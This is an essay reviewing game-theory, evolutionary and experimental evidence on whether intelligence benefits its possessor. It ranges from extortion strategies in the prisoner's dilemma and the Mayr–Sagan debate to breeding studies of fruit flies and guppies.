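In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is always better in a single round, but in repeated play each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, so cooperating can be better.

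Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can force the other to accept an unfair share of the gains. The extortioner cooperates with a fixed probability for each possible outcome of the last round. A player's surplus is whatever they earn above 1, the payoff when both defect. An extortioner with an extortion factor of 3 ensures that her average surplus is three times her opponent's.

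| Last round | Her payoff | His payoff | Her surplus − 3 × his surplus | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 0 | 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 5 | 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The number in the fourth column, divided by 26, is the change in her chance of cooperating from one round to the next, counting that chance in the earlier round as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she didn't. Over many rounds, these changes must average zero, because how often she cooperates can't keep rising or falling. Her surplus minus three times his must therefore also average zero, whatever he does. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, which is why they called such strategies "zero-determinant". They chose 26 for illustration,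 and any number from 13 up would enforce the same ratio.

If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. She earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73 per round, and he earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. He would earn 3 if they both always cooperated, but against this strategy he can't do better than 1.91, and if he always defected he would earn 1. Anything that increases his surplus increases hers three times as much.

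Her opponent can't escape by remembering more. Press and Dyson proved that however many past rounds he takes into account, she earns the same as if he had used some strategy with a memory as short as hers. Being good at learning doesn't help him either. In one of their numerical experiments, an opponent facing an extortion factor of 5 changed his strategy in small steps to improve his own score. In all ten versions of the experiment, he ended up giving her the largest score her strategy allowed, 3.94, while he earned 1.59.

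Press and Dyson think that an opponent can do better only if he has a theory of mind, meaning that he realises she chose her strategy and might change it. He can then refuse to cooperate, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will offer fairer terms. But if she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing won't get him better terms. She needed mathematics to discover the strategy, but once she has it, she gains by not thinking, much as Ben does in chicken.

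Another zero-determinant strategy lets her set his average score anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever he does, but no strategy lets her set her own. She also can't make the extortion factor as large as she likes. As it grows, the most she can earn approaches 4.33, but his reward for cooperating approaches 1, so he has almost no reason to cooperate.

### How people and populations respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested these strategies on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what kind of opponent it was. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, proportional to 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some programs were extortionate, including one with an extortion factor of 3. Others were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation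 but not to earn more than the student.

The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, as the mathematics predicts. But the strongly extortionate one earned only 19.2 cents per round, about half of what it would have earned from a full cooperator, while the strongly generous one earned 23.7. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in thirty facing generosity.

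A student who cooperated 10% less against strong extortion lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The students may not have had time to learn that cooperating paid better. Hilbe and his co-authors doubt this, because students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

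But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from a longer game in which people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Punishing a computer makes little sense, since it won't feel ashamed or offer better terms. So people in the earlier experiment were probably resisting what they took to be an unfair person, though they also had less time to learn.

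Extortion is harder for people to use on each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners earned less than generous players unless they received a bonus for beating their partners. More power can also make extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortioners with more power than their partners earned 27.1 cents, while equally powerful players who didn't extort earned 22.1. Their stronger position let these extortioners profit without having to reason better than their partners.

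An extortioner who wins every match may still die out, because when two extortioners meet, each earns only 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Adami and Hintze (2012) show in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that a related strategy, which sets the opponent's average score at 2, has a similar problem. They matched it against Pavlov, a simple strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

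| | Against the zero-determinant strategy | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-determinant strategy | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

The zero-determinant player beats Pavlov by 2.45 to 2. But both strategies earn 2 against a zero-determinant player, and Pavlov earns more against Pavlov than the zero-determinant player does, so Pavlov players earn more on average in any mixed population. Adami and Hintze found that Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction whatever the initial proportions, and a simulation with 1,024 players gave similar results.

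Zero-determinant players do better if they can recognise and cooperate with each other. They can then take over a population of players who always defect if they start with more than 20% of it. If their opponents also learn to cooperate among themselves, they need to start with more than 69%. Adami and Hintze therefore expect any advantage from better recognition to be short-lived. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (2013)* finds that generous strategies dominate in all but the smallest evolving populations.

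Extortioners do better when they never have to play each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games (2012)* finds that extortion is much more successful if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live inside it.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested whether more intelligent people do better when they play repeated games together. They used an intelligence test to sort participants into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise very similar, then had the members of each group play repeated games with one another.

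In a 2014 version of the study, Proto and his co-authors reported that higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation then rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. Members of the higher-scoring groups therefore earned more, since two players earn the most in total when both cooperate. They traced the gap in cooperation to small but persistent differences in how people responded when a partner had cooperated.

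They also found that intelligence mattered most when players had to weigh a gain now against losses later. With the payoffs above, someone who defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 immediately. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the defector loses 2 in each later round. With a three-in-four chance of another round each time, there are three later rounds on average, so the defector gains 2 but loses an average of 6. A player who notices only the immediate gain will defect anyway. When the researchers made the games shorter on average, the two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates, which suggests that the higher scorers were responding to incentives and weren't just nicer. Conscientious and agreeable people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

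This is good evidence that intelligence benefits a group whose members all have it, but weaker evidence that it benefits the individual, because everyone in a higher-scoring group also had higher-scoring partners. In *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same researchers compared sorted groups with mixed ones. Lower scorers earned more in mixed groups than in sorted ones, and higher scorers earned less. So part of the benefit of a person's intelligence went to the people they played with.

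Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. They also tested a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. When the two options paid fairly similar amounts, higher scorers who knew the scores tried to force their preferred option, and the players often failed to coordinate.

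## Evolutionary reasoning about why high intelligence is rare

The game models suggest that clever players do best when new situations keep arising, but they can't show how often that happens in nature. Some biologists have looked for an answer in the history of life. If high intelligence usually raised fitness, they would expect it to have evolved many times, as eyes have.

### The debate between Mayr and Sagan

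In the mid-1990s, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether radio telescopes could find civilisations on other planets (*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*). Both thought life probably exists elsewhere, but Mayr thought it would almost never become intelligent enough to build a transmitter.

Mayr based this on the history of life on Earth. For about 2 billion years, the only living things were cells without a nucleus, and none of their 50 to 100 lineages became intelligent. Neither did any of the millions of species of plants and fungi. Of the 60 to 80 early animal lineages, only the one that includes vertebrates led to high intelligence, and only one of the roughly 24 orders of mammals did. Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have existed and that only one could found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times.

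He could think of only two explanations. Natural selection might not favour high intelligence at all, since millions of other species get along fine without it. Or it might be extraordinarily hard to acquire, because brains need so much energy and because several unusual circumstances have to coincide. He mentioned a suggestion that human ancestors had to stop living in trees before mothers' arms were free to carry babies who stayed helpless while their brains grew. In support of the idea that intelligence is hard to acquire, he cited his own 1994 paper, *Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?*

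Mayr's count of species fits both explanations, but they have very different implications for the possessor. If natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence, an animal that has it leaves no more offspring than one without it. But high intelligence may only be hard to acquire, in which case it could be enormously useful to the few species that manage it.

Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. He added that a civilisation wouldn't need humanlike creatures, only ones able to build a radio telescope, and that many individually unlikely routes to such creatures may together add up to a good chance. Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes Sagan's principle, because bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart if being smart were better.

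Mayr overlooks the condition "other things being equal". An oak that could foresee a forest fire would still burn, because it couldn't move away. Intelligence is useful only to a body that can do different things in different situations, so its absence from plants is very weak evidence about whether it benefits a crow.

Sagan's best argument was that Mayr couldn't use Earth alone to show that technological species are rare on other planets. If one planet is enough to generalise from, Earth suggests that planets with life produce a technological species with billions of years to spare. If one planet isn't enough, Mayr's figure of one such species in 50 billion can't be applied to other planets either. Mayr objected that nobody had evidence that other planets were full of species, which is true but doesn't justify applying his own figure to them. Still, his count could be good evidence about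 life on Earth.

### The phrase "lethal mutation"

Mayr is now often associated with a stronger claim. Chomsky (2010), in *Human intelligence and the environment*, told an audience that Mayr had "basically argued" that intelligence is "a kind of lethal mutation". Neither this phrase nor Chomsky's example of beetles as a biological success appears in the debate with Sagan. In a later essay, *Prospects for Survival*, Chomsky introduces the phrase with "In other words", so it seems to be his own summary. Slijepcevic, in *The Astrobiological Cat*, similarly credits Mayr with the argument that big brains lead to nuclear war and environmental self-destruction. Mayr told Sagan that civilisations are short-lived and that natural selection may not favour high intelligence, but a trait that selection does not favour need not be lethal.

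Chomsky also finds it ominous that Mayr put the average lifespan of a species at about 100,000 years, roughly as long as modern humans have existed. But Mayr used that figure only to estimate how many species there have been. He noted that widespread, populous species can last for millions of years, and humans fit that description.

Chomsky measures success by numbers, and points out that mammals are few compared with insects. This measure favours small animals, regardless of their intelligence. A stretch of savannah that feeds one elephant could feed thousands of mice, but that doesn't show that intelligence is a disadvantage to the elephant. Citing the 3.8 billion years that bacteria have existed is also unfair, because it compares a huge branch of the tree of life with a single species.

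### What the rarity of intelligence shows

Mayr's count of 50 billion species overstates how many separate chances intelligence had to evolve because, as Sagan pointed out, the early single-celled organisms that Mayr counted as failures include the ancestors of humans. Counting species also makes almost any complicated trait look like a failure. Powered flight evolved only four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but it obviously benefits a swallow. Flight has been more successful in one respect, since fliers went on to form a vast number of species and only one species with human-level intelligence survives, but that species is very young.

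The count also depends on how much intelligence is required. Mayr required enough to found a civilisation, which only humans have done. He accepted that ravens, parrots, porpoises and apes have some intelligence, and thought that cephalopods, such as octopuses, possibly do too. *What's so great about human intelligence?* (Gregg, 2022) describes an experiment in which a stick suddenly pokes out of a hole in a wall. Crows are nervous unless they have seen someone go behind the wall, which suggests that they infer a hidden cause. Chimpanzees quietly take food that a rival can't see.

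Apes are weak evidence that intelligence evolves repeatedly, because they share most of their ancestry with humans. Crows are better evidence, since their last common ancestor with apes lived around 300 million years ago and probably had none of their cognitive abilities. Octopuses are even more distantly related to apes. So natural selection has probably favoured a fair amount of intelligence several times. But all these lineages stopped far short of human intelligence, which is what we would expect if each further increase brought a smaller benefit than the last while the drawbacks stayed just as large.

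Earth may also have only one technological species because the first prevents others from developing. Sagan suggested that slightly more capable species may eliminate their competitors. This could explain why no other ape has cities today, but not why no dinosaur built any, since dinosaurs had no competitor as intelligent as humans.

Finally, only intelligent beings ask how often intelligence evolves. Suppose it evolves on just one in a million planets that have life. Everyone who asks lives on one of those planets and finds at least one intelligent species there, just as they would if intelligence evolved on every planet. Human existence is therefore very weak evidence that intelligence is likely to evolve, which undermines Sagan's extrapolation from Earth. However, this selection effect doesn't explain why Earth has only one intelligent species. If intelligence evolved easily, there should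 usually have been several by now, so Mayr's argument still has some support. Sagan also argued that life must arise easily because it appeared so soon after the Earth became habitable. By the same reasoning, intelligence seems hard to evolve, because it took nearly 4 billion years longer.

### What a large brain costs

Whether high intelligence benefits an animal depends partly on what the animal gives up to have it. Zimmer (2004), in *When It Pays To Be Dumb*, points out that energy used by the brain is unavailable for keeping warm, building muscle or fighting disease. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, report that the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of its energy use. Gram for gram, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. The brain needs this energy even when a person has nothing difficult to think about.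 In newborns, its share is 60%.

In 1995, the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain how human ancestors got enough energy for large brains. Despite their large brains, humans use about as much energy at rest as expected for a mammal their size, so they must save energy elsewhere. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is unusually small. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that richer food, such as meat, allowed the gut to shrink and left more energy for the brain.

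Later research has made it less convincing that human ancestors fuelled larger brains by shrinking their guts. In 2011, Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 species of mammals and found that, after allowing for body fat, those with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and his colleagues found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees, after adjusting for body size. So human ancestors may have met much of the brain's energy needs by obtaining and using more energy, rather than by shrinking the gut. Needing more energy would still have been a serious disadvantage whenever food was short.

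If brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should keep them small where they are less useful. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of bats that hunt in open spaces. These bats need a lot of food but face few obstacles, and their brains are relatively small. Zimmer (2008) reports that flies bred to learn quickly also have disadvantages.

Large brains also make birth dangerous and childhood long. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which can't become much wider without making it harder to walk. Babies can instead grow more after birth, but then they depend on adults for longer and are more likely to die before they reproduce. If 5% of the young died each year, 77% would live to the age of five but only 46% to fifteen. A species that matured at fifteen would then need about two thirds more births than one that matured at five to produce the same number of adults.

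The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that thinking itself involves trade-offs. Medical Xpress' *Why aren't we smarter already?* (2011) summarises their examples. Drugs such as Ritalin help people who have trouble paying attention, but can make others perform worse. A driver who focuses on one thing may miss everything else on the road. Very vivid memories can also make life difficult, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where people can't stop remembering something terrible. Hills concludes that drugs might improve performance at a particular task but not in general.

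These examples show that people can have too much focus or too much memory, but not that they can have too much intelligence. A driver who concentrates on a road sign and ignores a cyclist is choosing badly what to attend to. The examples do help explain why intelligence is hard to increase, since improving one part of the mind may impair another.

### When cleverness pays because it is rare

The benefits of intelligence may also shrink as more individuals have it. Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, compares this to the necks of giraffes. An unusually tall giraffe can eat leaves that others can't reach, but it needs more food to support its larger body. As tall giraffes become common, they have to share the high leaves, until being tall is no better than being slightly shorter. Similarly, a few people who can work out where the deer will go in winter may eat very well, but if everybody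 can, the deer soon run out.

For example, suppose that clever animals, when very rare, leave 10% more offspring than others, and that this advantage shrinks steadily to zero as they become universal. Suppose also that growing a larger brain reduces their offspring by 4%. Clever animals will then increase until they make up 60% of the population, when their advantage falls to 4% and equals the loss. If the loss were 9.9%, they would never exceed 1% of the population.

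In either case, clever animals have no more offspring than the rest. A biologist who compared them would find no connection between intelligence and fitness, even though the clever ones used their intelligence every day to find food. So that finding wouldn't show that intelligence is useless.

Friedman's argument is better at explaining why members of the same species differ than why so few species are highly intelligent, because a clever monkey in Brazil doesn't make intelligence less useful to a bird in New Zealand. One of his readers objects that human intelligence can't have been in equilibrium, because the brains of human ancestors grew for at least three million years. That is a fair objection to a fixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium could have shifted gradually as food became easier to get.

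Friedman suggests that intelligence also varies within a species because high performance requires everything to go right. A sports car is faster than a family car but needs more repairs. Genes that could produce a genius under perfect conditions might often produce someone with serious problems instead.

### Why people have not already evolved to be cleverer

Bostrom and Sandberg propose testing any supposed improvement to human beings by asking why people have not already evolved it if it would be so beneficial. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and think there are three kinds of acceptable answer.

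The evolutionary trade-offs of greater intelligence have changed. Needing an extra 100 kilocalories a day for the brain might have starved a hunter-gatherer in a bad winter, but today that much food costs less than a chocolate bar. Caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous. The demands on people have changed too. Hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that people might now benefit from being better at abstract thinking even if it made them worse at smelling or at finding their way by landmarks.

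Another answer is that evolution could not produce the improvement, or has not had time to. Evolution has no foresight, so it can get stuck when every small change is harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which people might be better off without. A slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so natural selection may never get rid of it. Some improvements to the brain might likewise require several changes at once, each harmful alone.

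Even a simple improvement spreads slowly. If a gene raises fitness by a fraction s, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by about that fraction each generation, so going from one carrier in 10,000 people to one in two takes about ln(9,999)/s, or 9.2/s, generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, that is 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. If one person in 10,000 had carried such a gene 100,000 years ago, only about one in 180 would carry it today. So most people may lack some useful genes for intelligence simply because those genes are recent.

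The remaining answer is that intelligence, like contraception, can be good for people without raising their fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that greater mathematical ability might improve someone's life but lead them to have fewer children. They cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s which found that people with higher IQs had fewer children in many modern societies. Friedman's explanation is that clever people are more likely to notice that their own goals conflict with having as many children as possible, and to act on it.

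Anyone who gives this last answer has to say how the improvement would reduce fitness, and be willing to accept that effect. If a drug made people smarter and nobody could see why natural selection hadn't already done the same, the most likely explanation would be an undiscovered harmful side effect.

The first two kinds of answer correspond roughly to Mayr's two explanations. The disadvantages of greater intelligence may have outweighed its benefits, so that natural selection did not favour it, or selection may have been unable to produce it. Mayr did not need to consider well-being, because he was asking only how intelligence evolves. Together, the three answers make it quite plausible that greater intelligence would benefit many people today, even if it would have harmed their ancestors, but they don't show that any particular way of increasing it would be safe.

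### Good for individuals but dangerous for the species

Natural selection can favour a trait that harms the species, such as height in forest trees that compete for light. Bostrom and his co-authors give the peacock's tail as another example. Peahens prefer extravagant tails, but peafowl would probably be more abundant if all the males had smaller ones.

Gregg thinks human intelligence may be a trait of this kind. Understanding cause and effect helps a person find food or cure a disease, but it also allowed people to build nuclear weapons and the industries that are changing the climate. Lying can benefit the liar, but he thinks it is at the heart of human conflict. Chomsky describes how sensible decisions can add up to a disaster. A company director may know that emissions threaten her grandchildren, but if she gave up profits to reduce emissions, the company would replace her with someone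 who wouldn't. Common Dreams' *American Socrates* (2014) quotes Chomsky as saying that humans may be "a biological error".

Nothing in evolutionary theory rules this out, because natural selection can't act on an extinction that hasn't happened yet. It is much harder to establish whether it is true. One test would be to compare extinction rates in animals that differ in brain size but are similar in other ways, including body size and speed of reproduction. Such data exist for birds and mammals, but no other animal has the technology that worries Gregg and Chomsky.

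Humans are a single case, and the outcome isn't known yet. By Mayr's dates, people have had brains of roughly the present size for up to 300,000 years, but they have had nuclear weapons only since 1945. The danger therefore required a great deal of accumulated knowledge and large, competing states as well as intelligence. People can also use intelligence to change the rules that make harmful decisions profitable. Chomsky himself says that the United States had no financial crises for decades after introducing new regulations in the 1930s.

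A fair test would also include the dangers that intelligence removes. Sagan put the chance that an asteroid or comet would destroy civilisation in the next century at about one in 2,000, and only a species with advanced technology could deflect one. If impacts were the only natural danger that technology could prevent, technology that added a risk of more than one in 2,000 per century would make civilisation less safe overall. Human survival so far is weak evidence about the size of that added risk, because only survivors can estimate it. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are more informative, since survivors can count them and work out how close each one came to disaster.

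## Breeding experiments and field studies of animals

Evolutionary reasoning can explain why better learning might harm an animal more than it helps, but measuring the harms and benefits requires studying animals. Biologists have done so through breeding experiments, field studies and comparisons between species.

### Breeding flies that learn faster

*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) describes breeding flies for 51 generations under conditions that favoured a good memory. The researchers divided descendants of 2,000 wild flies from Basel into eight experimental and eight control populations. In each generation, 150 adults from each population could lay eggs on two jellies, one made from orange juice and the other from pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the jellies in the experimental cages contained quinine, which tastes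 bitter, and the flies laid less than 2% of their eggs on it. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine. A fly that remembered which fruit had been bitter would keep avoiding it.

After three more hours they replaced the jellies again and bred the next generation only from eggs that the flies then laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies with better memories therefore tended to leave more offspring. Because the bitter fruit alternated between generations, an inherited dislike of pineapple would help in one generation and harm in the next. The control flies never encountered quinine.

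At the start, the quinine had no detectable effect on where flies later laid their eggs. From about the fifteenth generation, the experimental flies consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter. The control flies could learn this too, but they needed three to five 45-minute sessions with quinine, while the experimental flies needed only one. After seven sessions, both kinds did equally well. The experimental flies also remembered for at least three hours, while the control flies forgot within two.

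The improvement carried over to apple and tomato jellies, which neither kind of fly had encountered before. Kawecki also reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that the experimental flies were better at avoiding a smell that had been paired with violent shaking, and at remembering it a day later. Selection had therefore improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences, though this ability is much narrower than intelligence.

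Mery and Kawecki calculated that by the twenty-third generation, better learning would give the experimental flies a fitness advantage of about 15% over the control flies. That figure applies to cages where the researchers had made learning useful. In the game models, habit eventually does as well as understanding if the situation never changes. But in a related experiment, flies evolved better learning even when the same fruit was bitter in every generation, so an inherited dislike of it would also have worked.

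### What the faster learners lost

The experimental flies were worse at competing for food as larvae. For *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki put eggs from each population into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain, whose eye colour made the survivors easy to count. They provided too little food for even half of the larvae to become adults. According to Kawecki, control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while experimental flies made up about 55% in theirs.

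For every white-eyed fly that survived, four control flies did, but only about 1.2 good learners. If the same ratios held when good learners and control flies competed directly, about 30% as many good learners as control flies would survive. That loss would far outweigh a 15% advantage in choosing where to lay eggs.

Scarce food seems to be essential to this result. Kawecki reports that in comfortable conditions, eggs from the experimental populations were as likely to become adults as eggs from the control populations. The flies also developed as fast, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young. But when food is short, a larva is at a disadvantage because of its learning ability before it has had to choose where to lay eggs, even if it never uses that ability.

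Inbreeding could have weakened the experimental populations, since only some of the flies in each generation became parents. To check this, Mery and Kawecki crossed these populations with each other, which should have reversed any effect of inbreeding. The larvae from these crosses still competed badly. Mery and Kawecki also found that learning itself can be harmful, because flies that had to learn repeatedly laid fewer eggs.

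Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning also lived 15% shorter lives on average than control flies. In the same study, flies from other populations bred for long life learned almost 40% worse than their own controls when young, but this difference disappeared as the flies aged.

The good learners probably lived shorter lives because some gene variants improve learning and also make flies age faster. Chance could have produced the link in one direction in those particular populations, but it is much less likely to have produced it in both. Kawecki doubts that faster aging matters much in nature, where few flies live long enough to grow old. He thinks the disadvantage in larval competition is more important.

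The larval trade-off also appears in both directions. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, Kolss and Kawecki (2008) bred flies that could develop on very poor food, and these flies learned less well as adults. But two breeding experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitoids, insects whose young grow by eating a living host.

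These results help to test Mayr's two explanations for why high intelligence is rare, that natural selection doesn't favour it and that it is hard to acquire. The flies already had enough genetic variation to evolve much better learning within about fifteen generations. If better learning had done them more good than harm in the wild, they would probably have evolved it already. This supports the first explanation for small improvements in a fly, but we can infer very little from it about the far larger change from an early ape to a human.

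### Wasps without a clear cost

Other species have not lost as much. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) compared parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning with control wasps and found no difference in lifespan, body fat, leg length (a measure of body size), or the number of eggs a female carried or offspring she produced.

There was one sign that fast learning had a disadvantage. When the researchers stopped selecting for it, the wasps gradually went back to learning at the original speed, and they did so faster than wasps for which the researchers had only weakened the selection. Without some disadvantage, there would have been no obvious reason for fast learning to decline. But the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, where the flies' disadvantage as larvae wouldn't have shown up either. The wasp experiment is therefore good evidence that fast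 learning doesn't always shorten life, but weaker evidence that it would do little harm when food is scarce.

Male roundworms bred for learning about smells were less active and survived less well than other males, but they fathered more offspring. A trait can therefore shorten an animal's life and still increase its fitness, so a single disadvantage doesn't settle whether the trait is worth having.

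### Guppies with larger brains

A fruit fly's brain has only about 100,000 neurons, so the experiment is worth repeating on an animal with a backbone. In 2011, the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues began breeding guppies, small fish from Trinidad, for brain size. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then compared each brain's weight with the weight they would expect in a fish of that length.

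In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) began with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their size, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines, while body size was the same.

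To test learning, researchers put a card with two symbols at one side of a fish's tank and a card with four symbols at the other. They put food only at the side with the number they wanted the fish to learn. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which side the fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. But large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts the smaller guts, although the comparison of 100 mammal species found no such pattern.

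The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the test might not have measured learning ability. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to connect the symbols with food. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, because their brains used more energy, or might have preferred four symbols to two from the start. They might also have seen the symbols more clearly, since the part of the brain that handles vision was larger too.

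In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that the fish had no other food during the experiment, so all of them must have eaten at the training sessions. In a separate test with pellets, large-brained females were no keener to eat than small-brained ones. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in their preference for two or four symbols. The researchers also argued that the vision region had grown only in proportion to the rest of the brain, so there was no reason to expect large-brained fish to rely more on sight.

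The reply deals well with the objection about missed training. It is less convincing on hunger, because the pellet test had a sample of only 24 and could easily have missed a difference. It is also less convincing on eyesight, because if the whole brain grows, the vision region grows with it, and the fish may see better even if the proportions stay the same. Kotrschal and his colleagues also mention that large-brained males learned a complex maze faster when the reward was a female. This test used a different task and reward, so it makes it more likely that the larger brains improved learning.

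### Guppies and a predator

Kotrschal and his colleagues then tested whether larger brains helped guppies survive. They built six artificial streams with shallow areas where the guppies could hide, and put 800 guppies in each, half of them large-brained. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild, to each stream. They counted the survivors every week until week 20.

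| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive at week 20 | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive at week 20 | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average than small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference to male survival. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males lost their advantage because they were also more colourful, which makes a fish easier to see. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The evidence that brain size affects the two sexes differently is mixed, since this difference was statistically significant in only one of their two analyses.

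The large-brained females' smaller broods could cancel out their better survival. By week 20, they were about 1.15 times as likely to be alive as small-brained females, but that advantage would disappear if each surviving large-brained female then had 13% fewer offspring. The streams also provided nearly as much food as the fish could eat, so the energy a large brain needs would have mattered less than it might when food is scarce.

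As Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) point out in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, laboratories often fail to reproduce the complexity of natural environments. Plentiful food may hide a drawback of better learning, and keeping every day the same may hide a benefit. These experiments can therefore show that better learning has drawbacks, but finding out whether its benefits usually outweigh them requires studying wild animals.

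### A count of 211 results

Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed studies that tested animals' cognitive performance and then recorded how well the same animals survived or reproduced. They screened 2,865 papers and found 45 suitable studies of 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between a cognitive measure and a measure of fitness. They excluded studies of brain size and of animals bred for intelligence, so their review is independent of the fly and guppy experiments.

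| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant relationship | 149 | 71% |
| Better performers had higher fitness | 48 | 23% |
| Worse performers had higher fitness | 14 | 7% |

Madden and his colleagues had planned a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes from different studies. After extracting the effects and sample sizes, they decided that pooling them wouldn't give robust conclusions. Such an average is hard to interpret when one study relates maze learning to the number of chicks and another relates problem solving to survival. So they counted how many results were positive, negative or not significant, a method called vote counting.

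Vote counting ignores the size of an effect, so it can make a small but real benefit look like no benefit. A small, consistent benefit would explain only some of the review's results. If cleverness always helped slightly, and each test had a 30% chance of detecting the benefit, about 70% of the results would be non-significant, which is very close to what the review found. But there would also be almost no significant negative results, and larger studies would detect the benefit more often. The review found 14 negative results, and larger studies were less likely to find a significant relationship.

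The results don't look like pure chance. If cognition had nothing to do with fitness, about 11 of the 211 results would be significant at the 5% level, split evenly between positive and negative. To get the 48 positive ones by chance, researchers would have had to run about 1,900 tests and leave most of them unpublished. That many hidden tests seems unlikely, but researchers can also find accidental results by searching separately among males, females, young animals and so on. Of the 62 significant results, 43 came with a restriction of this kind, such as applying to only one sex. None of the researchers registered their plans in advance, so readers can't tell which restrictions they chose before seeing the data.

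Better cognitive performance probably helps some animals in some conditions, and helps more often than it harms. The benefit is much less dependable than Sagan implied when he said that it is better to be smart than stupid. Sol and colleagues are more optimistic. They see growing evidence of benefits and write that studies with negative or null results are relatively rare. Their review and Madden's may disagree partly because a study can test many relationships and become known for the one that was significant. Madden's count includes the others, so it is a better guide to how often cognition predicts fitness.

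### Animals that gain and animals that lose

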